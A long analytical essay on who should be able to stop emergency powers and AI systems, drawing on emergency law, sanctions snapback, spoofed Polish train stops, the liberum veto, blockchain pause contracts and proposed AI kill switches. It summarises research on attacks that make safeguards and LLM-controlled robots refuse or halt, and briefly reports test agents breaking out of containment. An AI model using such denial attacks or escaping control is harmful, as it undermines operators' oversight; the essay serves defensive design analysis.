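By late 2025, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the Act, and roughly half were still in force. The oldest, declared over Iran in November 1979, had lasted more than 45 years. Congress had ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, by joint resolution in April 2023. President Biden, who had already planned to end that emergency in May, signed the resolution. All the others that ended did so because a president ended them or let them lapse.

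Many of the surviving emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress supports, and Congress may leave them alone for that reason, so these counts do not show that they are wrongful. But the result is close to the reverse of the seven-official rule, because one person can start an emergency and it takes two thirds of a legislature to stop it. Nobody had proposed this arrangement. It arose because the power to stop an emergency relied on a legal device that a court struck down in an unrelated case, while the power to start one survived.

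### Raising the threshold over time

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a different rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress could vote. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60% of the vote, the following two 70%, and every later extension 80%. Without the required votes, the emergency would end by default.

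Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which extending an emergency takes increasingly large majorities in the legislature. After about six months, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by withholding their consent. He drew on South Africa's constitution, under which a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension takes a simple majority, and each later one takes 60%. The reasoning behind both is that speed matters most at the beginning, when there is no time to assemble broad support, and that a government that still needs emergency powers months later should be able to persuade its opponents.

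Adrian Vermeule, another legal scholar, objected in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006) that Ackerman's own reasoning undermines his proposal. Ackerman expects frightened politicians to give a president too much power after an attack. If he is right, the same politicians seem unlikely to adopt his limits, or to keep them once they become a constraint. Congress could simply pass another law to replace the escalator. The objection is strong against an ordinary statute but weaker against a constitutional rule like South Africa's, which is harder to change in a panic.

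The escalator is also steep for a small group such as the seven officials, because its percentages translate to four votes, then five, five and six. At 6-of-7, two absences are enough to end the operation, which happens in 15% of votes if each official is available 90% of the time. Under the earlier formula for the best threshold, raising the requirement from four votes to six makes sense only if the relative danger of a wrongful approval has grown 256-fold.

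That increase is possible if the original threat has probably passed, but time alone doesn't show that it has. Ackerman has a different concern, that legislators in an emergency may vote out of fear or loyalty instead of on evidence. A rising threshold is therefore better suited to powers a leader might want to keep for their own sake than to technical operations that simply take a long time.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

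In 2015, the UN Security Council adopted a rule under which continuing sanctions relief for Iran required agreement but ending it did not. Iran had agreed with six world powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions in return. The Western governments wanted the sanctions to come back if Iran broke the agreement, but the Council's normal procedure would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

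The resolution solved this by requiring a vote to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than a vote to restore them. Any party to the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Britain and France were both parties to the agreement and permanent members, so either could end the relief alone by giving notice and then vetoing its continuation, and no other country could prevent it.

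Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A proposal from Russia and China to allow six more months failed by the same numbers a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Neither resolution needed a veto to fail, and the sanctions would have returned even if the Council had never met.

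Under this default, the sanctions could return without a majority vote, but governments still had to agree that somebody had validly triggered it. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after it withdrew from the agreement, and most Council members said it had no right to because it was no longer a party. In 2025, Iran, Russia and China likewise rejected the European notice as invalid, although this time the UN formally restored the sanctions. Their practical effect still depends on each government's willingness to enforce them. If an AI system's authority expires at a fixed time that every bank can check for itself, instead of when somebody reports a serious breach, the banks can avoid part of this kind of dispute.

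## When an easy stop becomes a saboteur's veto

The argument over the Iran sanctions was about who had the right to trigger them. A stop order for an AI system raises the same question, and a system with automatic safeguards can also halt without an order. Suppose a terrorist group wants the freezing system off for one afternoon so it can move its money. It could cause a halt, or benefit from one, in five ways.

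### Five routes to a hostile stop

| Route | Example | Does requiring a second vote help? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider fakes the signal | Someone forges a stop order in an official's name | Only if each official has to prove their identity separately |
| An outsider creates conditions that trigger an automatic stop | Someone plants records that look like signs of a serious fault | No, because nobody votes |
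| An enemy bribes or threatens an insider | An official votes to stop in return for money | Yes |
| A holder pursues a private aim | An official stops the system before it freezes a friend's account | Yes, unless another holder shares the aim |
| A holder threatens to stop | An official demands a bigger budget for leaving the system alone | Yes, unless two holders bargain together |

On the earlier figures, an enemy has a 30.2% chance of controlling at least one of the seven officials and a 4.4% chance of controlling at least two. Those figures assume that officials are corrupted at random, but an enemy with money can look for the cheapest one. Suppose each official has a price that is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1 million, and the enemy knows all seven prices. The three lowest prices then average $125,000, $250,000 and $375,000, so one vote costs $125,000 on average, two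 cost $375,000 and three cost $750,000. Needing a second vote triples the price, which may defeat a small criminal group, but a foreign state could easily pay it. The better protection is probably that the enemy has to approach a second person, who may report the offer.

### Faked stop signals on the Polish railways

Polish trains have a radio-stop system that applies the emergency brake when a train receives a particular radio signal. On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody broadcast the signal near Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Further signals elsewhere brought the weekend's total to nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across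 Poland* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that another 25 were disrupted the following Tuesday.

The radio signal that stops Polish trains is unencrypted and needs no proof of who is sending it, as Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) explains, so nobody had to break into anything to send it. In effect, the stop threshold was one person with a suitable radio. Requiring two signals would not have helped, because the same person could have sent both. The system needed a way to check the sender, and people had long known this. Schneier (2023), in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who says that radio and train enthusiasts had described the command online for years.

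A reasonable argument for an open signal is that a track worker who sees a car stuck on the line can use it without a password, while checking the sender would sometimes shut out an honest person in an emergency. But far more people can use radio-stop than an ordinary emergency brake. Hackaday's *Polish railways fall victim to cheap radio attack* (2023) points out that a passenger has to be on the train to pull the brake, whereas anyone within radio range can use radio-stop, which also makes the culprit harder to catch. At the time, the railways planned to move to a more secure radio system by 2025 and keep the old one only for shunting and a few other uses.

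Police arrested two men in Białystok on the Sunday over three false signals that morning in the north-east. One of them was a serving police officer. The arrests did not establish who was behind the other incidents or why. During some of those, the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin played over railway radios. Notes from Poland quotes a deputy interior minister who saw an attempt to destabilise the country before October's elections, and a security website that called the incidents pranks. Either a saboteur or a prankster could easily send the same signal, so officials could not tell from the halt alone how worried to be.

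### Stops that outsiders induce

In the summer of 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to an NPR report carried by LAist, a coned car stays frozen until someone removes the cone, and the group had done this dozens of times in a few months. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* adds that a technician has to come and reset the car.

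The activists created a situation in which the car's own rules required it to stop. They did this without giving an order or forging anything, so no number of votes in the company's control room would have changed the result. The rule is sensible because driving on with an unexplained object on the hood would be more dangerous than waiting.

The protest did little to disrupt the service as a whole. Mission Local describes one night when the group took up to 45 minutes to stop two cars, and company crews could reach a coned car in as little as ten minutes. At that rate, the companies lost perhaps 20 minutes of driving combined. Cruise, one of the two operators, told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet, though it warned of congestion for residents. But stopping two cars was enough to get the activists the attention they wanted before a state regulator voted on expanding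 the service.

AI models have an equivalent of the cone. A safeguard is software, often itself a model, that screens requests and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes an attack that makes safeguards block harmless requests by adding a short piece of text to them, whereas most attacks try to get something harmful through. With full access to the inner workings of Llama Guard 3, a screening model, an attacker could block over 97% of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters. Without such access to GPT-4o, the best rate was about 16%. Two countermeasures reduced the attack's success, but the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests.

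GPT-4o is now an old model, but its successors are also vulnerable. Many AI systems look up documents before they answer. For each question they tested, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, planted one document in the collection that the system searches. The document presented the subject of the question as dangerous or legally restricted, without containing any instructions, and the model often declined to answer. Across nine models and three sets of questions, the attack succeeded on 62.1% of questions that the model would otherwise have answered, even with a filter that screened new documents for hidden instructions. Without the filter, GPT-5.2 refused 68.5% to 94.5% of the time, depending on the question set.

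The attack also carried over from one model to another. Documents developed against a small model, Llama-3-8B, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models to refuse for similar reasons. If so, an organisation that uses three models to monitor a system, and halts it when two of them flag a problem, gets much less protection than three independent checks would give. One document may trigger all three, so the models' errors again share a cause, in this case one chosen by the attacker. The attacker must foresee the question and be able to add a document, so a system that reads only a bank's own records is hard to attack this way. One that also reads news reports and company filings is more exposed, since outsiders write those.

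Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested what happens when several alarms seem to agree. They simulated a household robot controlled by a language model and inserted false safety warnings into the transcript of what the robot hears. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot stopped, from the least to the most affected of four models.

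| False warnings | Robot stopped |
|---|---|
| One | 38–74% |
| Two, the same | 36–75% |
| Two, different | 66–97% |
| Three, the same | 29–80% |
| Three, different | 79–98% |

Repeating a warning had no consistent effect, but adding a different warning had a large effect. The models appear to treat two different warnings as independent evidence of danger. A careful engineer would do the same, but the inference was wrong here because a single attacker sent both. A threshold for automatic alarms therefore protects a system only if no one person can reach enough of the alarm channels to meet it.

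Steinberg and Gal also tried to fix the problem by changing the model's instructions. Telling the model to distrust everything it heard cut the average rate of stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Telling it to wait for at least three signals within five seconds cut the rate to 9.1%. Under that instruction, one model rarely stopped, but in 81% of trials it acknowledged the warning or alerted a person instead of continuing its task. These were simulations, and Steinberg and Gal tested only changes to instructions. They expect better results from checking who is speaking before the words reach the model, a check the Polish railways lacked.

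Some researchers want to use induced stops for protection. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) distinguishes an internal kill switch, which changes the AI agent, from an external one, which works through the web pages and other material the agent reads. Anyone who controls that material can use the external switch. A bank could use it to halt a criminal's agent at its website, but if it works on every agent, a criminal could also use it to halt a government's AI agent.

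### A parliament that any member could stop

From the middle of the 17th century until 1791, any one member of the Sejm, the Polish–Lithuanian parliament, could end its session by objecting, which also cancelled every law the session had already passed. This power was called the *liberum veto* (Latin for "free veto"). The justification was that all nobles were equal, so a majority had no right to overrule even one of them.

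The veto had not always been so strong. Early in the 17th century, an objection blocked only the law it was aimed at, and other deputies often persuaded or frightened the objector into withdrawing. Later, the Sejm came to treat all the laws of a session as a whole, so an objection to one destroyed the rest. This made a deputy's vote much more valuable to a buyer. Someone who wanted to block an army reform could now use any deputy with a grievance, even one unwilling to speak against the army.

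About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto. Failures became more common over time. In 1669, for the first time, a veto broke up a Sejm before it had finished its business. Under King Augustus II, who reigned from 1697 to 1733 with one interruption, 8 of 18 sessions passed laws. In the next 30 years, only one session did.

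Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to veto reforms that would have made the country stronger. It is harder to tell how much of the paralysis foreign money caused. Polish magnates also bought deputies, and some deputies opposed reform without a bribe because they believed they were living in a golden age that needed none. Some historians have suspected that Władysław Siciński, who is often credited with the first veto, was acting for the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł when he blocked an extension of the session in 1652, but the historian Henryk Wisner found no evidence of it. Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the country's decline and eventual partition, while the political scientist Dalibor Roháč credits it with restraining kings and helping to protect religious tolerance.

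A large body with a 1-of-n stop is especially easy to corrupt. Suppose a chamber has 150 deputies and each has a 1% chance of being open to bribery. There is a 78% chance that at least one is, and a 44% chance that at least two are. With seven equally honest officials, the chances are 6.8% and 0.2%.

The Sejm could avoid the veto by meeting as a confederation, which decided by majority, and a confederated Sejm abolished the veto in 1791. Foreign powers had by then defended it for decades, since anyone who benefits from an easy stop has reason to keep it. In 1793, another confederated Sejm approved the second partition of the country under pressure from Russia and Prussia. Under majority rule, bribing one deputy was no longer enough to block a decision, but the Sejm still had no protection against an enemy strong enough to threaten the whole chamber.

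### Private aims and threats

People can misuse the power to stop an action even when no outsider is paying them to. Until the early 1990s, IBM had a procedure called "non-concur", which let department heads block a company-wide strategy that didn't suit their own department. The dispute then went to more senior managers and could take months. The department heads were loyal employees doing what they thought was their job. Louis Gerstner, brought in to revive IBM, abolished the procedure.

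Someone who can stop an action may gain more by threatening to stop it than by stopping it. In October 2016, the European Union could not sign a trade agreement with Canada because Belgium needed the consent of its regional governments and one of them, Wallonia, refused. Wallonia agreed at the end of the month, after winning assurances about farming and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court to review the agreement's system for settling investors' claims. Wallonia could use its refusal to bargain only until it consented, whereas someone who can stop an action has the same bargaining power for as long as the action runs.

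Many people would call Wallonia's conduct ordinary democratic politics, and a voting rule can't distinguish a principled objection from extortion. It can only limit what one objector can demand. Suppose an operation is worth $7 million to a government, and each of the seven officials can stop it alone and wants $2 million for their department in return for not doing so. The demands add up to twice what the operation is worth, so the government abandons it, although smaller demands would have left everyone better off. Under a 2-of-7 rule, no official could carry out such a threat alone.

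### Whether a mandated kill switch creates a new target

In July 2026, the old argument about vetoes extended to a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

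The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects that the switch would bring new dangers for critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, a switch that turns off the agents becomes a way to turn off the services. It calls the switch a backdoor, a weakness built in on purpose, and predicts that attackers will find it.

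Its main evidence is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. CyberScoop concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put secrecy at risk, whereas a kill switch risks availability. The comparison is also weak because the flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. That is closer to a rogue agent disabling its kill switch than to an enemy seizing one. The Clipper Chip is therefore better evidence that a mandated control may fail when the government needs it than that an attacker will use it.

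Lieu's case for the bill rests on the opposite danger, that a rogue model won't be stopped. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), he calls it imperative that AI systems have a kill switch and that the government has clear authority to shut down rogue models. His argument would justify some risk of wrongful stops, but it doesn't address the possibility that someone steals control of the switch.

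A more direct answer is that the target already exists. An AI company can shut down its own models today, so an intruder with enough access to the company's systems can do so too. A law that made companies maintain and test this ability would add little for an attacker to aim at. The danger would grow if companies complied by building a new remote control, and most of all if one command could halt a model everywhere. If a thousand institutions depend on the same model, whoever bribes or impersonates the person with that command has stopped all thousand at once. (Several smaller switches, each for one customer or one region, would be less attractive to steal, though slower to use against a model that has gone wrong everywhere.)

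### When a few hours are enough

A halt of a few hours may be all that people plotting to seize power need, though it would be only a nuisance for most government functions. Suppose an AI system compares the results from every polling station with the totals that the election authority publishes, and counting takes six hours. Plotters who want to change the totals need the system off for only one night. Once the authority has declared a winner, switching the system back on may not undo what follows. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, similarly says that making a robot unavailable at a critical time can matter as much as making it do something dangerous.

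The usual measures of reliability don't capture this danger. A system that works 99.9% of the time is off for almost nine hours a year. If a single six-hour fault strikes at random, it has about a 0.14% chance of overlapping with the six-hour count. A saboteur can time the fault to hit the count, which raises that chance to close to 100%.

The earlier 5% chance that an enemy controls a given official is also too low here, because plotters inside a government already know the officials and may have helped appoint them. If the chance is 20% for each official, plotters can find at least one accomplice 79% of the time, at least two 42% of the time and at least three 15% of the time. Requiring a second vote still helps, but far less than it does against a foreign bank robber.

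### How serious the danger is

A common reply is that a halt is easy to see and easy to reverse. This fits the Polish case well. The whole country knew the trains had stopped, those near Szczecin were moving again within about two and a half hours, and the operator said passengers had never been in danger. If the government had made radio-stop harder to use and two trains had then collided, the harm would have outweighed the benefit of preventing such halts.

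The reply is weaker when the halt can be repeated easily or falls just before a deadline. If a service takes two and a half hours to restore and somebody can fake a new signal as soon as it returns, they can keep it off even though each halt is reversible. Some halts are also hard to see. In Steinberg and Gal's simulations, robots that no longer stopped outright often stalled in ways that an operator could mistake for normal work. Even when everyone sees a halt, they may disagree about its cause. Plotters who stop an election monitor can call it a technical fault, and they only need people to believe this until the count is over.

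Saboteurs often have other ways to stop a system. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that a person close enough to play false warnings to a robot could also unplug it or block its path. If an enemy can cut the freezing system's network connection, guarding the stop button achieves less. Suppose the enemy has a 25% chance of halting the system in some other way. The total chance of a hostile halt is then 48% under a 1-of-7 rule and 28% under a 2-of-7 rule, compared with 30% and 4% if the stop vote were the only way in. Raising the threshold is still worthwhile on these figures, but it cuts the danger by less than half instead of by six sevenths. Saboteurs will also prefer the method that is easiest and least likely to get them caught. A radio, for example, lets them stop a train without having to stand beside the line and block it.

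The most important objection to making an action hard to stop is that it protects whoever has captured the system. Suppose plotters control five of the seven officials and use their votes to start freezing the accounts of opposition parties. If stopping takes one vote, either of the other two officials can stop the freezes. If it takes two votes, both must act, and if it takes three, they can't stop the freezes. In general, if k of n officials must approve a start, those who didn't approve it can stop the action only if the stop threshold is no higher than n − k, which is two in this example.

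The table uses the 20% chance for each official. The last column gives the chance that plotters who control enough officials to start a system also control enough to prevent a stop.

| Stop threshold | Plotters can halt a protective system | Plotters who can start a system can also prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-7 | 79% | 0.3% |
| 2-of-7 | 42% | 8% |
| 3-of-7 | 15% | 100% |

A 2-of-7 rule looks like a good compromise if every honest official notices the abuse and votes against it, as the last column assumes. But if plotters control exactly five officials and each of the other two has a 60% chance of acting, at least one of those two acts 84% of the time and both act only 36% of the time. Requiring a second vote nearly halves the danger to a protective system, but in this case it also more than halves the chance of stopping a captured one.

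## Limits on the power to stop, and rules for restarting

Requiring a second vote to stop the freezing system makes sabotage harder, but it also makes it harder to stop anyone who has captured the system. An organisation can instead let one official stop the system alone, but limit how much of it the stop covers, how long the stop lasts and how often the official may use it, and set what the official risks by using it.

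The clearest examples come from financial services on blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single company controls. Programs called smart contracts hold users' money and move it automatically. A thief who finds a flaw in one may be able to empty it within minutes, so some services let a small group pause it. Public code sets the limits on the pause, so anyone can check them.

### Proof of identity, scope and graduated steps

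Optimism is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A designated deputy can pause withdrawals from it, but only with a cryptographic signature. The Polish railways' radio-stop had no such check. A signature requirement stops a forger who doesn't have the key, but it doesn't stop a bribed official, whose signature is genuine, or an honest one misled by planted records.

The drawback is that an official who loses the key can no longer stop anything. Lido, a service that pools users' deposits on Ethereum to earn rewards for them, checks for this regularly. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* requires each committee with the power to pause to send a test message at least once a year. A committee that misses the deadline loses the power until Lido's voters restore it. If a committee lost its keys the day after a test, the loss could still go unnoticed for nearly a year. Optimism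 has also held drills, and its *Superchain withdrawal pause test* records one on a test network on 14 April 2025.

A narrow stop does less damage, so an organisation can let fewer people order it. Lido proposed requiring four of six committee members to approve each new deposit but letting any one of them stop deposits, because some members might help an operator steal the money. Stopping deposits leaves existing users unharmed, but pausing withdrawals traps their money, and Lido required three of six votes to do that.

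In the freezing system, an official could stop one case or one bank's accounts instead of everything. This makes it harder to pursue a private aim unnoticed, since an official who wants to protect a friend would have to single out the friend's case. However, an official who has seen one wrong match may not know whether the fault affects one case or all of them.

Graduated steps limit how severe a stop is. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for example, distinguishes between slowing, suspending and shutting down a system. One official might be able to require human approval for each new freeze, while completely halting the freezing system would take two votes. A single hostile official could then cause a delay but not an outage. However, an intruder who controls the system would keep some access to it until a second official votes for a halt.

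### Short pauses with a fixed number of uses

GateSeal was Lido's first emergency pause on withdrawals. It could be used only once, for a pause of at most 14 days, because Lido thought it "utterly reckless" to give a committee an open-ended power to pause and resume withdrawals. *CircuitBreaker* describes GateSeal's successor. The table compares the terms of both with Optimism's. Its first row is based on *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, the second on Lido's *Emergency Brakes* and the last on Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*.

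| Pause | Who can trigger it | Length | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateSeal, first terms | 3-of-6 committee | 6 days | One, by 1 May 2024 |
| GateSeal, later terms | 3-of-6 committee | 11 days | One, by 1 March 2026 |
| CircuitBreaker | The committee assigned to each contract | 21 days | One per contract, until voters restore the right |
| Optimism | Its security council, or a deputy | About 3 months | One, until the council resets it |

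A pause has to last long enough for the people who decide what happens next to reach a decision. Seven officials who can meet within hours need a much shorter pause than Lido, where holders of voting tokens make the major decisions through slow votes. For GateSeal, Lido used twice the reaction time of its voters plus one day, which gives 11 days for a five-day vote. The forum proposal *CircuitBreaker* allows 21 days: five for a vote, five more in case too few people take part, four for a mandatory delay, and seven for investigation and preparation. As decisions became slower, the pause became longer, and a corrupt committee could do more damage.

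A limit on the number of uses reduces what an official can gain by threatening to stop. Suppose the $7 million operation described earlier runs for 30 days and its value builds up evenly. An official who could halt it for good might demand $2 million. If the official can only pause it for one day, the threat is worth at most $233,000, and all seven officials' threats together are worth $1.6 million.

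An attacker could use up the stop on purpose by provoking a pause with a small theft, waiting for it to end, and then carrying out a large one. On Optimism, if the council doesn't reset the pause before it expires, withdrawals resume and nobody can pause them again. Lido's 21-day pause leaves time for a vote, which takes at most 14 days, to restore the committee's right to pause before the current pause ends.

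GateSeal also expired if nobody used it, and Lido had to deploy and approve a new one each time. Its designers had made renewal inconvenient so that Lido would move towards a permanent solution. In the discussion of *CircuitBreaker*, one supporter pointed out that any gap between expiry and renewal would leave Lido without a fast pause. GateSeal's expiry date, like the one in the 2012 weapons directive, would have removed a safeguard.

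Extending a pause can require broader agreement than starting one. Under *LIP-28*, once someone has triggered GateSeal, five of six members of a second Lido committee can extend the pause until token holders vote to end it. They can do this only if depositors are contesting a decision by the token holders, a process that slows down the voting. On Optimism, the deputy can neither lift nor extend a pause. According to Optimism's *Superchain Configuration*, the council can extend one by restarting the three-month timer, and permanently blocking withdrawals requires approval from 75% of the council.

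Under the Optimism rules, a holder can also keep a chain paused beyond the time limit for a single pause. A pause can apply to one chain (a separate network within the system) or to all of them, and each type of pause has its own timer. The holder could pause one chain for three months and then, just before it resumed, pause all the chains for another three. Similarly, an official with one pause per bank could halt 40 banks one after another, so the limit should cover all of an official's pauses together.

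Nobody triggered GateSeal in three years, according to *CircuitBreaker*. The committee therefore didn't abuse its power in that time, but nobody has seen how these limits work during a real theft.

### Making a stop expensive

MakerDAO, now called Sky, tried to discourage wrongful stops by charging the people who called for them. It issues Dai, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, and holders of its MKR tokens voted on its rules. A minority of holders could shut the system down, to escape a malicious majority or to prevent theft through a bug, by depositing enough MKR in a special contract. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* explains that depositors permanently lost their tokens, even if the total deposited was too small to trigger a shutdown.

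MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) proposed raising the threshold from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR. Some participants in an October 2021 MakerDAO debate about the same figure worried that too high a threshold would make it impossible to trigger a shutdown quickly enough, according to the meeting notes *G&R #163 Snippet*.

*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a June 2022 analysis, examines whether an attacker could profit from a shutdown. The attacker borrows 110,000 MKR, sells them at $1,500 each, triggers the shutdown, and buys them back after the price falls to $75, gaining about $157 million. Triggering the shutdown requires a deposit of 150,000 MKR, which costs $225 million, so the attacker loses about $68 million. With the old threshold of 100,000 MKR, the deposit would have cost $150 million and the attacker would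 have made almost $7 million.

The cost also falls on people with good reasons to stop the system. According to the analysis, a holder who learned of a serious bug would do better to sell their MKR than to destroy it. But a state that wanted to damage MakerDAO might not care about losing $225 million. The shutdown was also meant to protect against a malicious majority, but that majority could watch the deposits build up and disable the shutdown before they reached the threshold.

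For these reasons, the analysis suggested considering whether to disable the shutdown. Sky (2025) proposed doing this, as part of a switch to a new voting token, by setting the amount of MKR needed to trigger a shutdown to infinity. MakerDAO's *Legacy Executive Proposals* records that the proposal passed on 16 May 2025 and took effect on 19 May. The same package let the governing majority cancel its own decisions during the 48 hours before they take effect, but the minority lost its separate power to trigger a shutdown.

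### Reasons, review and loss of the right

US federal courts also make people pay for a wrongful stop, but they return the money if the stop was justified. A temporary restraining order forbids an action while a court considers the case. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one judge issue the order without notifying the other side, but only if sworn facts show that irreparable harm will otherwise happen before the other side can be heard. Whoever requests the order must normally provide security, which compensates the other side if the order was wrongful.

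The judge has to record the hour of the order, the harm it prevents and the reason for acting without notice. The other side can ask the court to lift the order on two days' notice. The order expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge finds good cause to extend it for the same period again or the other side agrees to a longer extension. A preliminary injunction, which lasts longer, requires notice to the other side. The Supreme Court blocked one way of avoiding these rules in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), when it treated a restraining order that had outlasted the time limit as an injunction, which a higher court could review.

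A restraining order thus becomes harder to keep in place as it goes on. One judge may make every decision, but extending the order takes more evidence and argument rather than more votes. One person asks for the order and another, the judge, decides on it, whereas an official in the freezing example does both jobs. Separating them would make sabotage harder, but even an urgent court order can take hours, during which the faulty system would send hundreds of wrong instructions.

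Officials can instead give their reasons in writing within a few hours of the stop. This would let colleagues check the claimed fault and would make a private motive harder to hide. Publishing the explanation at once might reveal to a terrorist group which accounts the government was investigating, so colleagues could see it immediately and the public later.

An independent review can then look for bribes, threats and suspicious timing. It shouldn't penalise an official just because there was no fault. On the earlier assumptions, a real fault occurs on one day in a thousand, while each official has a 1% chance per day of voting to stop by mistake. Only about one pause in 70 would respond to a real fault, and officials who expected a penalty for the other 69 would soon give up stopping the system. With so many honest false alarms, a saboteur would also be hard to identify from a single one.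 Reviewers would learn more from a pattern, such as an official whose pauses keep coinciding with large withdrawals.

If the review finds abuse, the official can lose the right to stop. Optimism's council can take this right away from its deputy at any time. But five captured officials could falsely accuse the other two of abuse to take away their right to stop, so the decision should be made by a body that the officials who start the system don't control. Lido avoids this problem by removing a committee's right after every pause, so nobody has to decide whether the pause was justified.

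### Restarting as a separate decision

Like the EU rules described earlier, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires that releasing a machine's emergency stop permit a restart but not cause one. The release must be deliberate, and the instructions must tell users to inspect the machine first. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, explains that a person must remove the hazard and then reset the stop at the device that triggered it, not from a control room. Someone who goes to the device is presumably more likely to notice somebody still inside the machine.

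On a factory floor, someone has to go to a stop button to release it, but a colleague of the person who pressed it can usually do so. The equivalent for an AI system is to check the evidence that led to the stop. Restarting should not require the consent of the official who ordered the stop, because a saboteur in that position could keep the system off forever.

OpenAI's tests in July 2026 show what can go wrong when work restarts soon after a stop. Staff resumed security tests two days after taking the compromised software store offline, and agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. Removing the access the agents had gained did not stop later agents from finding another way out.

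*Restarting by lapse of time* means that the system resumes when the pause runs out. Machine standards don't allow this. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an earlier edition of the ISO standard, says that a stop must stay in force until somebody resets it by hand. Automatic restart prevents a saboteur from prolonging a pause by doing nothing. But people who want a faulty system running can delay the investigation until the pause runs out. A saboteur who can pause the system again without limit can also keep it off almost continuously. With 24-hour pauses and an hour between them, it would be off 96% of the time.

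*Requiring as many votes to restart as to start* prevents a small group from reviving a dangerous action, but it also gives the officials who lost the first vote another chance to block it. Suppose the start passed by five votes to two and one of the dissenters orders a pause. If nobody changes sides, restarting needs all five supporters. If each is independently available 90% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one is missing. The vote also offers little protection if the five approve the restart out of loyalty to their first decision, without examining the fault that led to the pause.

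*Restarting after a finding that the fault is cured* deals most directly with the reason for the stop. It works poorly when someone has invented the fault, because an engineer can't repair a fault that doesn't exist and may not be able to prove that there isn't one. A saboteur can also report a new suspicion whenever the engineer clears an old one. If plotters control the system, they can appoint an engineer who will approve it without inspecting it. Whoever chooses the engineer may therefore have more power over the restart than any of the seven officials.

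These rules work better together. A short pause can end automatically, because the delay is small and a single official may have ordered it without cause. A longer pause has the support of several officials, so there is more reason to require evidence of a repair before restarting.

### A tiered rule for the seven officials

The seven officials could adopt these rules:

- Any one official may pause the system for 24 hours, once in any 30 days.
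- Any three may extend a pause to 14 days in total.
- Any five may restart the system early or end the action for good.
- If nobody acts, the system resumes when the pause runs out.

Suppose an official pauses the system at 9 am on Monday. If two others join by 9 am on Tuesday, the pause lasts two weeks from when it began. If five officials decide by Monday afternoon that there is no fault, the system resumes then. If neither happens, it resumes on Tuesday morning.

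A lone saboteur can turn the system off for one day in 30, or 3.3% of the time, compared with 100% if a stop had no time limit and nobody could overrule it. The officials can reduce this further by voting to restart early. Suppose a vote takes six hours, each of the six honest officials is available with a probability of 0.9, and they get only one attempt. At least five are available 89% of the time, so the average pause lasts about eight hours and downtime falls to 1.1%.

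Early restart is risky when the alarm is real. If each official has a 0.6 probability of noticing a real fault, as assumed earlier, there is a 4.1% chance that at least five of the other six miss it and could then restart a faulty system. Letting them see the first official's reasons before they vote should reduce that chance.

Honest mistakes cause more downtime than one saboteur. If each official has a 1% chance per day of ordering a mistaken pause, each has a 26% chance of ordering one within 30 days. The seven officials together would order about 1.8, and if each lasted the full 24 hours, the system would be off for about 6% of the month. Mistaken pauses also leave fewer officials able to respond to a real fault. By the end of the month, there is a 1.6% chance that every official either misses the fault or has no pause left, ten times the 0.16% chance of failure under an unlimited 1-of-7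 rule. An independent reviewer could restore the right to pause to officials who had acted reasonably, which would also make it harder for an attacker to exhaust their pauses with false alarms.

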